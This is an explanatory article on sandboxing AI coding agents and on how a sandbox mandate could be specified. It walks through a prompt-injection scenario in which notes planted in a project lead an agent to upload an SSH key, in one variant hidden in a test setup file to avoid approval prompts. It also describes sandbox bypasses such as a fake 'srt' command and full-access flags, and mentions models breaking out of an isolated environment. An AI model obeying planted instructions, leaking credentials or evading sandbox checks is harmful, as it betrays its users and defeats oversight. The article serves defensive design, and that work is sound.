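# Mandatory sandboxing of AI agents: rules, platform norms and effects on software ecosystems

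## What is a sandbox for an AI agent's tools?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. Many agents work directly on their users' computers, where they edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts which files, network addresses, processes and credentials a program can reach. An agent's sandbox applies these restrictions to the commands the model requests. Some coding agents start with a sandbox switched on, others offer one as an option and a few have none, so for now the choice is mostly the user's. Whether users keep that choice depends partly on what a sandbox can enforce.

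In AI policy, "sandbox" also has a largely unrelated meaning. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which an authority lets a company test a new product under its supervision, and may relax certain rules during the trial. The European Union's AI Act uses the term this way. Such a programme does not itself restrict which files software can access, and a company could join one with an agent that runs without any technical confinement.

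### How an agent acts on a computer

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition and describes the loop in detail. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, the session so far and descriptions of the available tools. If the text the model returns contains a tool call, meaning a request for a single action such as reading a file or running a shell command, the program parses it, runs the tool and appends the result to the list of messages. The model then receives the longer list and produces its next step. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the program reaches a limit on steps.

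All of the model's access to the disk goes through the software around it, which engineers call the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the runtime environment that connects an agent's memory, skills and tool interfaces. The harness carries out tool calls and applies permissions. It runs some calls at once, refuses others, and puts the rest to the user in an approval prompt, a request to allow one particular action.

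An agent is local when its tools run on the user's own machine with the user's access rights. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works this way on developers' laptops. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the model runs in the cloud while the harness executes its commands on the laptop, by default with the user's full permissions.

That default exists because operating systems attach permissions to accounts. When a person starts a program, it runs under that person's account, and any program it starts normally does too. A text editor, a downloaded script and a test runner can therefore all read the user's SSH key, a private file that proves the user's identity to remote servers. The system does not record which commands a person typed and which a model produced.

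Agents can also get tools from other programs. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, and it often runs on the same machine as the agent. A local MCP server has the user's full rights unless somebody confines it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, advises users to write their own servers or choose providers they trust, and does not security-audit any MCP servers.

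This matters more because models don't follow only their users; they read instructions and data in one stream. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents in the style of OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant that users extend with third-party skills, and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted text in a shared context. A sentence planted in a web page or a source file can therefore influence the model much as the user's own request does. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content an agent reads to make it act against its user. Pirch and colleagues doubt that anyone will make models reliably resistant to it in the foreseeable future, and they treat the model as a wholly untrusted component.

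An agent can cause harm without an attacker. In *Sandlock*, a paper on a Linux sandbox for agents, Wang and Zheng (2026) list an unintended recursive delete among the dangers, along with a stolen key. Rashidi (2026) argues in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that confinement helps with or without an attacker, because even a perfectly aligned model can do damage if nothing limits what its commands can do, and a hijacked model can't carry out an action that the layer beneath it blocks.

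### What a sandbox restricts

Reading and writing files need separate limits, because limiting reading protects secrets while limiting writing protects against damage. A sandbox can have one limit without the other. Codex, for example, can by default read almost anywhere but write only inside the workspace, the folder in which the user started it. Even there, it keeps a few directories read-only, including the one where the version-control program Git stores a project's history and settings. Git can run scripts from that directory, so a program able to write there could plant a command that the user would later trigger outside the sandbox.

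The simplest network rule is to allow no access. But agents often need package registries and documentation sites, so the common compromise is a network allowlist, a list of the only destinations a program may contact. Wang and Zheng point out that filtering by numerical address and port is not enough, because an attacker's endpoint may share an address with a legitimate service. They want rules that also cover the host name, the path and the type of request. The design in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) filters by domain. Its sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy running outside it, which checks each domain and prompts the user about new ones.

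Processes are the least obvious of the four. A confined program might kill another program, attach to it as a debugger and read its memory, or get an unconfined program to act for it. For example, Linux desktop programs exchange messages through a channel named D-Bus. According to the documentation of Bubblewrap, a Linux tool for building sandboxes, if the person setting up a sandbox leaves that channel open, a program inside can use it to have the system's service manager run commands outside the sandbox.

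Some credentials, such as SSH keys, are files, but an access token may sit in an environment variable, a named value that each program passes to the programs it starts. Blocking file reads doesn't protect a secret that is already in the program's own memory. A more thorough approach is to keep the secret outside the sandbox, so that the agent can use it for its job but has no copy to leak. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the Git program in the sandbox holds only a limited credential. A proxy outside the sandbox verifies that credential, checks that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch, and only then attaches the real token. *Aegis OS* (2026), a research design for running several coding agents on one machine, also keeps raw keys out of the agents' environment variables.

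### How the boundary holds

A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, using requests known as system calls. The lightest kind of sandbox uses the kernel to check these requests, while the program still runs on the ordinary system among the ordinary files.

On macOS, the sandboxing mechanism is Seatbelt. The harness writes a profile (a list of rules) and runs the command under it with `sandbox-exec`. The rules can cover file paths, network hosts and ports, and which programs may run (jmmv.dev, 2019). In *Aegis OS*, each command gets a fresh profile that blocks all outgoing connections except to the local port where the proxy listens. A program that tries to bypass the proxy gets an "Operation not permitted" error from the kernel.

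This works well, but agent makers on the Mac depend on a tool that Apple has not promised to keep. *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)*, in the General Commands Manual, marks the utility as deprecated and points developers to Apple's App Sandbox instead. In *Restricting child process sandbox*, Quinn, an Apple support engineer, told developers that the company does not support custom sandboxes and has never publicly documented the profile format.

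Linux offers parts rather than one finished product:

- **Landlock** lets a process give up rights without needing an administrator. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, sets out the procedure. The process declares which kinds of access it wants the kernel to control, lists the directories and ports it still needs, and then applies the rules to itself. From then on the kernel denies everything else of those kinds. Nothing can lift the rules afterwards, though the process can add stricter ones. Landlock's network rules name ports and not hosts, so a rule that opens the standard port for secure web traffic opens it to every website. A domain allowlist needs a proxy or some other supervisor on top.
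- **Seccomp** filters system calls by their number and arguments. It cannot follow a pointer into the program's memory, which is where the name of a file sits, so it can block a whole type of request but cannot tell a private key from a source file. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, such filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for people who build them.
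- **Bubblewrap** starts a program with an empty file system and adds only the directories that the caller names. It can also hide other processes and remove the network. A key folder that nobody added is simply absent. The level of protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to the tool, as its maintainers stress.

According to Wiesen, Windows had no ready-made equivalent that suited a coding agent. OpenAI combined restricted access tokens, separate local user accounts and firewall rules to get a similar effect.

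With any of these, the user has to trust the kernel and whoever wrote the rules. Wang and Zheng describe Sandlock, which combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervising program. They count the kernel, the supervisor and the agent's runtime as trusted, and they leave kernel flaws out of scope.

A container replaces more of a program's environment. It gives the program its own set of files, taken from a prepared image, and uses kernel features to give it a separate view of processes and the network and to limit its memory and processor time. Because a container still runs on the host's kernel, a kernel flaw can undo it just as it can undo Landlock. The software that sets up containers must also be trusted. Rashidi cites a flaw in runc, a widely used program of this type, that let a crafted container reach the host's file system. Access to container tools is dangerous too. Bubblewrap's maintainers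 warn that an ordinary user who can command Docker, the best-known container tool, can trivially become administrator of the machine, and the same would be true of an agent.

gVisor is a middle option between containers and virtual machines. It runs a second kernel, as an ordinary program, between the confined code and the host's kernel, which then receives far fewer requests directly. Anthropic uses gVisor to run code for its claude.ai chat service, according to InfoQ (2026).

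A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. A program that compromises that kernel controls only the guest, and must still defeat the hypervisor, the layer that divides the physical machine between guests, to reach the host. Security then depends on the hypervisor and the processor features it uses, which are generally a smaller surface to defend. But the agent needs access to the user's project, and any folder shared with the guest for writing is as exposed to damage as it was before. This was part of OpenAI's reason for rejecting Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, because Codex needs to work on the user's actual files and tools, not on a separate desktop.

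WebAssembly is a portable instruction format. A program in this format cannot make system calls and can only call functions that the surrounding runtime gives it. IronClaw, a security-focused relative of OpenClaw, runs tools this way, gives them access only to workspace files and checks their web requests against an allowlist. The user has to trust the runtime and every function it exposes. Pirch and colleagues report that IronClaw's sandboxing does not cover tools it reaches through an MCP server. Developers must also compile each tool to WebAssembly first, which is reasonable for a small plug-in but much harder for a project's existing compilers and test runners. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, lists WebAssembly and microVMs as the favoured isolation methods in runtimes for long-lived agent sessions.

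### Why checks in the harness are not enough

Some agents rely on their harness, which already examines every tool call, to enforce all of this. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode has permission rules and a parser that analyses the text of commands, but no isolation underneath.

The harness checks a command only once, before it starts. For example, `pytest`, a common command for running Python tests, starts Python, which loads the project's test files, and those files may start further programs. None of these later steps is a tool call, so none passes through the harness. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a rule that forbids a command matches the command as written, and a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. A rule against `curl`, a standard program for sending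 data over the web, has no effect on a Python script that opens its own connection. Hostile code can also rename a forbidden tool or write its own version, according to Wang and Zheng. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment describes one such harness check, on commands that would delete critical folders, as "a permission gate, not a sandbox".

OpenAI's first Windows prototype only partly did this. It tried to block network access by setting environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address, and by placing dummy programs where the real SSH tools would be. Child processes inherited those settings but could ignore them, and a program with its own networking code would bypass them. Wiesen calls the protection "only advisory", and the team replaced it with a firewall rule.

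An operating-system control applies to a process and everything that process starts. The kernel checks each request when it arrives, whichever program sent it and whatever the original command looked like. For example, OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide for Codex users, states that Git, package managers and test runners all inherit the limits of the command that launched them.

A sandbox covers only the process it is applied to and that process's descendants. Claude Code applies its sandbox to the tool that runs shell commands. An MCP server that the harness launches separately does not descend from those commands, so it runs outside the sandbox by default. Anthropic's sandbox software can wrap the server too, but someone has to set that up.

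### One failing test, three sessions

Suppose a developer asks a local agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs the test, sees an error that mentions a data file, and opens the notes stored beside that file. Someone has added a paragraph to the notes telling the reader to upload the contents of the user's SSH folder to a given address before running the tests. Many models would ignore this instruction, but suppose this one follows it this time.

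With no sandbox and no approval prompts, the model outputs a shell command that reads the private key and sends it with `curl`, and the harness runs the command under the developer's account. That account can read the key file and the network is open, so the upload finishes within moments. The agent then repairs the test, and the developer sees the passing test they asked for.

If approval prompts are the only safeguard, the result depends on how the attacker words the instruction. The agent can read the notes without a prompt because they are inside the project. The upload command triggers a prompt that shows the key folder and an unfamiliar address, so an attentive developer would refuse. But developers may not stay attentive. InfoQ reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of approval prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure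 does not show that people approve attacks, but it does show how habitual approval becomes. A more careful attacker would avoid the revealing command. The planted text could instruct the agent to add a few lines to the test's setup file and then run `pytest`. The developer would see one prompt for editing a test file and another for running the tests, both of which are part of the job. The upload would happen during the test run, after the last prompt.

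In the third session, a sandbox limits file reads to the project and the system's libraries, and network access to a package registry. The agent makes the same edit and runs `pytest`, this time without a prompt. When the setup code tries to open the key, the kernel returns a permission error under Seatbelt or Landlock, while under bubblewrap the file does not appear in the sandbox. Even if a mistake in the rules had left the key readable, the upload would fail because the attacker's address is not on the allowlist.

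Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it could read. Without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox, including its network rules, by tampering with files outside the workspace. In this session, a sandbox that lets commands read nearly everything, as Codex's does unless the user denies particular paths, would depend on the network limit alone to keep secrets from being sent out.

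The attacker still influences the model. The model receives the error as the result of its tool call and may request to run the tests again outside the sandbox. Codex sends such a request back to the approval flow, so the developer still sees a prompt, though such prompts are less frequent and more unusual than before.

The file limit would not have helped in a similar case from OpenAI's documentation, which Willison reproduces. The planted text is a bug report containing a command that uploads the project's most recent commit, the latest saved set of changes. A coding agent has to be able to read that commit to do its work, so only a network limit could keep the commit on the machine.

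## What would a sandbox requirement have to specify?

A rule that said only "AI agents must run in a sandbox" would permit the leak in OpenAI's example. An agent with restricted file access and an open network is in a sandbox by any ordinary use of the word, but it could still upload the commit. Nobody could check compliance with the rule either, because people use "sandbox" so loosely. In *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, the developer georgebuilds complains that one team means a Docker container, another a microVM, and another a read-only flag on a folder.

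A usable rule must specify who imposes it, which agents and which of their parts it covers, how strong the sandbox's boundary must be, what happens when the sandbox cannot start, and who may make exceptions.

### Five degrees of compulsion

Product makers, administrators, platform owners and legislators can all push people into a sandbox, but with very different force:

1. Available: the product includes a sandbox, and the user has to switch it on.
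2. On by default: the product starts with the sandbox on, and the user can switch it off.
3. Enforceable by an administrator: whoever manages an organisation's computers or accounts can require the sandbox, and ordinary members cannot turn it off.
4. A condition of distribution: the owner of a platform, such as an app store, refuses to carry agent software that runs outside a sandbox.
5. Required by law: a legislature or regulator obliges developers or organisations to use one.

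A sandbox that is only available, or on by default, lets the user run the agent without it. The other three degrees allow mandates because somebody else can make that choice, but they differ in reach. An administrator's rule binds one organisation, so an employee could be under a mandate at work and run the same agent without a sandbox at home. The administrator may also decide not to impose a rule. A platform owner's rule binds every developer who wants to use the platform, though some may find another route to their users.

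How strictly sandboxing is required is separate from how good the sandbox is. A law could require a weaker sandbox than a cautious developer would choose voluntarily.

### Which agents, and which parts of them

Octopus Deploy, which sells software for deploying applications, distinguishes local agents from shared ones. A developer assembles a local agent from their own mix of MCP servers and personal credentials, while a company builds a shared agent for a specific task and often hosts it as a web application. Octopus Deploy argues that the model in a shared agent only turns text into text, and that the tools it calls are typically ordinary web services, which the company can secure with its existing policies. On this view, "sandbox" has little meaning for a shared agent.

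The argument works for an agent that issues refunds through a payment service, for example. Limiting its access to files would not prevent a wrong refund, but capping the amount would limit the loss. The argument works less well for a shared agent that runs code the model has just written, and Octopus Deploy itself describes Microsoft and Amazon services that sandbox such code. The need for a sandbox therefore seems to depend more on what an agent's tools can do than on where it runs. An agent that can execute commands or code needs a sandbox wherever it runs. If it can only call a fixed set of services, it mainly needs narrow permissions on those services.

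A sandbox requirement would also have to specify which components it covers. A rule that covered only shell commands would leave out the harness's own file tools, which can change a file without starting a shell. It would also leave out hooks (commands the harness runs at set moments, such as when the user submits a prompt) and separately launched MCP servers. Extensions and skills can bring in further code. A rule that covered everything the agent's software starts would close these gaps, but it would need exceptions, because many MCP servers exist to reach something outside the project, such as a database or a calendar.

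### NVIDIA's list as a sample specification

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls as mandatory and six as recommended. It comes from the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The main threat it addresses is prompt injection through repositories, configuration files and MCP responses.

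| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known-good destinations | Mandatory | Prevents an attacker from taking data out or opening a remote shell |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Some files there run automatically, such as a shell's startup file, so a planted line could later run outside the sandbox |
| Block writes to agent configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | These files define hooks, skills and local MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox |
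| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Makes it harder to explore the machine |
| Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Limits the damage that hooks and local MCP servers can do |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel through virtualisation | Recommended | Limits the risk from kernel exploits |
| Ask the user each time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended | A single approval would otherwise cover later actions that the user has not seen |
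| Supply secrets by injection | Recommended | Keeps them out of the agent's environment |
| Manage the sandbox's life cycle | Recommended | Prevents code, intellectual property and secrets from piling up |

NVIDIA wants the operating system, not the harness, to enforce these limits.

The mandatory controls do not require hooks and MCP servers to run in the sandbox, but they partly make up for this by stopping the agent from rewriting the files that define them. A hijacked agent therefore can't add its own hook, although a faulty MCP server that the user installed still has the user's full rights. The controls also don't restrict reading, so only the network rule protects secrets outside the workspace, as with Codex's defaults.

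NVIDIA is unusually precise about who may override a limit. It recommends a company-wide list of critical files outside the workspace that the agent can't access, even with a user's approval. The agent also can't change its own configuration files, even with approval; the user has to edit them by hand. It may read and write freely elsewhere in the workspace, and an administrator can allow specific exceptions, such as reading one particular key. Everything else is denied by default, but the user may approve it case by case. For example, a developer could approve a connection to an unfamiliar website but not a change to their shell's startup file.

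NVIDIA's guidance would need work to become a rule. "Known-good" has no fixed meaning, and NVIDIA tells readers to adapt the controls to their own use and risk tolerance, so an auditor would have no firm standard to check against. None of the nine controls covers a sandbox that fails to start.

### When the sandbox cannot start

Software can fail closed, by refusing to run without its sandbox, or fail open, by running anyway. GitLab, a platform for storing, testing and releasing software, has tried both.

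GitLab's agents work through automated jobs called flows, which run on machines called runners. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes how the platform runs flows inside the Anthropic Sandbox Runtime. By default, a flow can write only to its working directory and the temporary folder, cannot read the SSH folder, and can contact only the local machine, the customer's GitLab site and GitLab's own agent service. Agents on users' own computers have a separate sandbox. According to GitLab, the sandbox for flows became generally available in version 18.8, and administrators gained control over its network rules in 18.11.

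The sandbox applied only if the job's container image included SRT, the session ran on a runner, and the job had permission to create the isolated views of the system that SRT needs. If any condition failed, the flow ran without the sandbox and the log showed a warning. The network rules didn't apply either, so the job could reach any destination its runner could reach. An administrator might have set a strict allowlist for the whole company without knowing that some jobs ran without it. In GitLab's words, "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected." The warning was easy to miss because people are less likely to read the logs of jobs that succeed.

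GitLab chose this design to keep work going when a sandbox was unavailable. Its *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) shows that sandboxing can interrupt work. On 3 June 2026, a change to the default configuration proved incompatible with the sandbox's network proxy. Projects with the default setup could not start flows while sandboxing was active, but custom setups were unaffected. The fallback did not help because the sandbox itself was available. Failing closed causes further stoppages because a missing package or permission also halts the job.

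GitLab (2026) announced version 19.6 on 19 November 2026, with a setting named "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". The owner of a top-level group, or the administrator of a self-managed installation, can switch it on for all projects in that group or installation. With the setting on, a job fails with an error if SRT is missing or cannot create the sandbox, and a project can't opt out in its own configuration file. GitLab's sandbox was already on by default, and administrators can now enforce it, but only in organisations that select the setting.

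Even then, the requirement only checks that the job has a command called `srt`. A project that uses a custom image or runs a script before the flow controls which program has that name, so a short script that ran whatever it received could pass for the real `srt`. GitLab therefore warns that the setting cannot guarantee isolation in such projects. GitLab reads the project's configuration file only from its default branch, which gives some protection because reviewers may see an edit before it takes effect.

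A firewall on the runner would be harder to bypass because it sits outside the job. GitLab recommends one for jobs that might run without the sandbox. It would also restrict network access for a job with a fake `srt`, but it would not protect files inside the job.

### Measuring the strength of a sandbox

A requirement could set a minimum strength if people agreed on how to measure it. The most systematic attempt so far is georgebuilds' taxonomy, published in March 2026. It divides protection into seven layers: separation from the host computer, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over particular actions, and logging. Each layer receives a strength score from 0 to 4, along with a score for how finely someone can adjust the control. The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the strength scores roughly as follows:

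- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the program can bypass the limit or opt out of it. OpenAI's first Windows prototype, with its network settings that programs could ignore, would score 1 for the network.
- 2: separate software enforces the limit, and the program cannot escape it from inside, but an operator can reconfigure it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the limit, and even the operator cannot loosen it during the session. Landlock and Seatbelt belong here.
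- 4: the protected thing is absent, as when a sandbox has no network device or a secret never enters it.

A single overall score would hide the differences between layers. georgebuilds gives E2B, a service that runs agents' code in microVMs, a 4 for separation from the host, a 2 for the network and a 1 for credentials. The credentials score is 1 because secrets sit in environment variables that the agent can read. Under the taxonomy, data theft counts as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. That threshold is specific enough to put in a rule. Both E2B and Claude Code's local sandbox would fail it, because each scores 1 for credentials.

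Another scoring rule, which limits a layer's strength to 1 if it has an "escape hatch", is harder to apply because it is debatable whether an approval prompt counts as an escape hatch. If it does, Codex's sandbox would score 1 wherever a user can approve running a command outside it.

The scores are also not yet reliable enough to support a mandate. The chief executive of Coder, a company that sells development environments, points out in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that the project inferred nearly all its scores for 26 products from documentation. Under the scoring guide, such results are preliminary. He tried to score the environment from which two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but mostly could not, because it was described publicly as "highly isolated" with no details of the isolation mechanism or the limits on files. A regulator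 would need the power to demand such details. He also notes that no layer covers the response after containment fails, such as a kill switch or automatic replacement of stolen credentials.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) examined fewer products but tested them directly. They installed five on the same kind of Linux server with default settings. They counted how many of 14 kernel features linked to known exploits a confined program could reach, ran 28 checks for leaked details of the host, and looked at whether an operator could add seven standard Linux protections. They also studied each product's history of flaws, the age of its isolation software, and whether anyone continuously fuzzed that software (fed it malformed inputs to find bugs).

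| Product | Isolation | Exploit-linked features reachable (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28) | Protections an operator cannot add (of 7) | Isolation software, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Second kernel | 5 | 2 | 1 | Current |
| E2B, self-hosted | MicroVM | 7 | 0 | 0 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 11 | 0 | 0 | Current |
| Daytona | Container | 11 | 10 | 5 | Current |
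| arrakis | MicroVM | 12 | 1 | 0 | Unchanged for at least 471 days |

Code that can reach a kernel feature can't necessarily exploit it, but the table still makes it hard to rank products by type alone. The container product, Daytona, leaked far more about its host than the others, as its shared kernel would suggest, but the three microVM products also differed widely. At least 44 days after the makers of E2B's microVM software released a fix for a serious flaw that might allow a sandbox escape, E2B's default self-hosted version still lacked it. The taxonomy's 4 for E2B is based on its design and doesn't account for such a delay. The version running in E2B's own cloud is not public.

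Andronchik and Lokhmakov assess separately whether a product resists escape, hides the host, accepts extra protections and receives fixes promptly, and they don't combine the results into one score. No product passed all four tests without reservations, and only gVisor passed the escape test without them. They also don't treat a lack of published vulnerabilities as proof of safety. The software beneath microsandbox has none, but they found no public fuzzing or academic study of it either, so they consider its remaining flaws unmeasured.

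The study leaves network rules and the handling of secrets to later work. It does not attempt live exploits or test the lightweight kernel sandboxes, such as Seatbelt, that agents use on laptops.

### Naming a technology or a result

A rule can name a technology, such as a microVM, so that developers know what to install and an inspector can check it quickly. But Andronchik and Lokhmakov's results suggest that a microVM requirement could sort products badly. It would have accepted arrakis, which had gone at least 90 days without the fix for a critical leak of host data, and rejected gVisor, the strongest of the five against escape. GitLab's setting has a similar weakness on a smaller scale, since it checks for a command called `srt` rather than for actual isolation.

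The alternative is to specify a result and test for it. For example, a rule could require that a sandboxed program be unable to send a planted secret to an outside server. This takes more drafting. In a guide to isolation, AI Engineer recommends stating which assets the sandbox protects, what the program may do, where the trust boundary lies, which components must work correctly, and what assumptions remain. A tester needs the first two to tell a breach from permitted behaviour.

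Red Hat (2026) built a test of this kind. Its engineers gave a local agent a Git patch that made a harmless change to a web application but carried a prompt injection. They also ran a server that logged everything sent to it, so they could see whether data had actually left. The same test works for any isolation technology. GitLab likewise describes a flow that customers can run to print evidence of what their own sandbox permits.

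Such tests can miss a leak through an approved destination. GitLab's optional list of recommended domains includes GitHub's service for sharing snippets and Amazon's file storage, where anyone, including an attacker, can open an account. GitLab warns that data could leave this way. InfoQ (2026) adds that if an attacker compromises an approved service, the allowlist can become "a bridge rather than a barrier". Testers would therefore have to try sending data through approved destinations too, because a sandbox that blocks every unlisted address could still leak in either case.

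Escape through the kernel is harder to test. Andronchik and Lokhmakov dropped the method of replaying known exploits because it shows only whether those particular attacks work. For this risk, a rule would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the type of isolation and how quickly the supplier installs fixes. The most checkable requirement would probably combine a minimum type of isolation and a deadline for security updates with tests of the file, network and credential limits, repeated whenever the configuration changes. A planted-secret test could expose a fake `srt`, and a microVM that nobody had updated for a year would violate the deadline.

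## Which agent products already require a sandbox?

None of five widely used coding agents requires people who install it on their own computers to run every command in a sandbox. OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor turn on a sandbox by default, while Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot leave theirs off. Google's Gemini CLI has relied on approval rules. An employer's administrator can require the sandbox in Codex, Claude Code and Copilot, although developers who use Claude Code can still bypass the requirement.

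Cornelißen's *Agenten-Sandbox* (2026) compared the first four products on 8 October 2026, using the vendors' documentation. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source agents, including Gemini CLI. The rows for Cursor and Gemini CLI are based on these two comparisons, and the other rows are based mainly on vendors' documentation.

| Product | On by default? | What the sandbox covers | What runs outside it | How a user avoids it | Can an administrator forbid that? | Degree of compulsion |
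|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | Shell commands and everything they start | MCP servers, app connectors, browser and computer use, commands approved to run outside | Full-access mode, or `--yolo` | Yes | On by default; enforceable by an administrator |
| Claude Code | No | Shell commands and everything they start | File and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers, mods, excluded commands | Leave it off, or exclude particular commands | Partly: users can still exclude commands | Available; enforceable with a gap |
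| GitHub Copilot | No | Tools and commands that Copilot starts, including some local servers | Local MCP and language servers where the sandbox does not support them | Leave it off | Yes | Available; enforceable by an administrator |
| Cursor | Yes, in the recommended mode | Most shell commands | Commands already allowed, local MCP servers | Allow commands to run directly | Unclear | At least on by default |
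| Gemini CLI | No isolation in the version Rombaut examined | – | Shell commands | – | Unclear | Unclear |

### What each default permits

Codex has the strictest defaults. In a folder under version control, it can edit files and run commands without asking, but it has no network access and needs approval to write outside the workspace. For other folders, it recommends a read-only mode. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also describes a flag, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` (`--yolo` for short), that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. OpenAI does not recommend this, but anyone who controls their own installation can do it.

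Codex may still be confined when a user gives it full access. Its Linux sandbox may fail inside a Docker container, because the container can block operations the sandbox needs. OpenAI then advises users to make the container provide the isolation and to run Codex with full access inside it. An inspector who looked only at Codex's settings would count this as a violation, even though the container might isolate Codex well.

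Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the user turns it on by typing `/sandbox` or changing a settings file. Commands can then write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. Their network traffic must go through a proxy that starts with no allowed domains. Sandboxed commands can still read most files on the machine, including SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials, and they inherit any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables.

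Claude Code users can protect secrets from sandboxed commands, but they must name each one. They can hide the file or variable from the commands, or give the commands a placeholder that the proxy replaces with the real value when a request goes to an approved host. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so typing `/sandbox` alone does not turn on either protection.

GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of its Copilot sandbox on 2 June, in which typing `/sandbox enable` restricted Copilot's shell commands for that session. GitHub (2026) announced general availability on 7 October for the Copilot command-line tool, the Copilot app and sessions in the VS Code editor that use a component called Agent Host. The sandbox costs nothing extra and can limit access to files, the internet, local networks and the credentials for Git and GitHub's own command-line tool. Cornelißen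 found that users still had to switch it on.

Cursor's recommended mode, Auto-review, runs already permitted commands directly and other shell commands in a sandbox where possible. A language model on Cursor's servers decides about the rest. Cornelißen notes that Cursor warns against treating this model as a security boundary. The sandbox blocks network traffic except to common package sources, but the agent can read files outside the project without asking.

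The default settings differ most in whether a sandbox is running and how it handles network access. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all leave most of the user's files readable by default.

### The parts of an agent that stay outside

Claude Code's built-in tools for reading, writing and editing files, fetching web pages and searching the web follow permission rules instead of the sandbox's limits. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading the SSH folder, the file-reading tool can still open it. Likewise, the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the web-fetching tool.

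In the failing-test example, a hijacked model could avoid the shell by using the file tool to read the private key and then the web tool to fetch an address containing the key's contents. Only the permission rules and the user's approvals would stand in the way. In Anthropic's design, a permission rule that denies reading a file also applies inside the sandbox, but a sandbox setting doesn't apply to the file tool. An administrator who wants to protect a folder from both routes therefore needs a permission rule.

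There is a reasonable case for leaving file tools outside the sandbox, because a file tool performs a single operation on a path that the harness can see. Harness checks are weak against shell commands, which can start further programs. The case for file tools does not extend to hooks and local MCP servers, which can run arbitrary programs. Claude Code starts both with the user's full access, as it does language servers (programs that analyse code for an editor) and several helper commands. "Mods", which run their own code inside Claude Code, are also unsandboxed.

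OpenAI's *Permissions* makes a similar distinction for Codex. Its sandbox profiles apply to local commands, while MCP servers, app connectors, and browser and computer use have separate controls. For example, Codex always asks for approval before an MCP or app tool call if the tool's description marks it as destructive. This helps when the model might misuse an honest server, but a malicious server could leave out that description.

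Copilot's sandbox covers more of the agent than Codex's, but unlike Codex's, it is off until the user enables it. Cornelißen reports that once it is enabled, local MCP servers and language servers run inside it by default, unlike in Claude Code and Cursor. GitHub's announcement limits this to servers "where supported". A mandate that required only that the sandbox be on would therefore protect Copilot users more broadly than Claude Code users.

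Some commands can also run outside a sandbox with permission. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, the model can ask to run it again outside, and the user's permission mode and rules determine who approves. Codex users normally decide on similar requests themselves, but can pass them to a second AI agent that checks for signs of data theft, credential probing, destructive actions and lasting damage to security. Under OpenAI's default policy, this reviewer denies critical-risk actions and allows low- and medium-risk ones. If the review times out or fails, the action does not run.

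### What an administrator can lock

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes managed defaults, which set how Codex starts but can be changed by the user during a session, from requirements, which the user can't override. An administrator can ban full access by allowing only the read-only and workspace-write modes, which also blocks `--yolo`. If a developer's settings conflict with the list of allowed modes, Codex uses a permitted value and notifies the developer. OpenAI applies this requirement to its own staff's use of Codex, together with a network policy that allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

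Requirements can cover parts of Codex that the sandbox does not. An administrator can approve MCP servers by name and identity, which makes Codex disable all others, and can turn off browser and computer use. Administrators can also block Codex from reading particular files, but on Windows this rule applies to Codex's direct file tools and not to reads by shell commands, according to OpenAI's mid-2026 documentation. A developer who tested the rule by asking Codex to open a forbidden file would see it work, even though a script could still open the same file.

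Companies on ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise plans can set requirements centrally, which Codex downloads after the user signs in. It keeps a signed copy for later use. If that copy is missing or out of date and the download fails, Codex starts without the central requirements, so a network fault could suspend the sandbox mandate. Administrators can reduce this risk by placing the same requirements in a system file or a Mac device profile, neither of which depends on the download.

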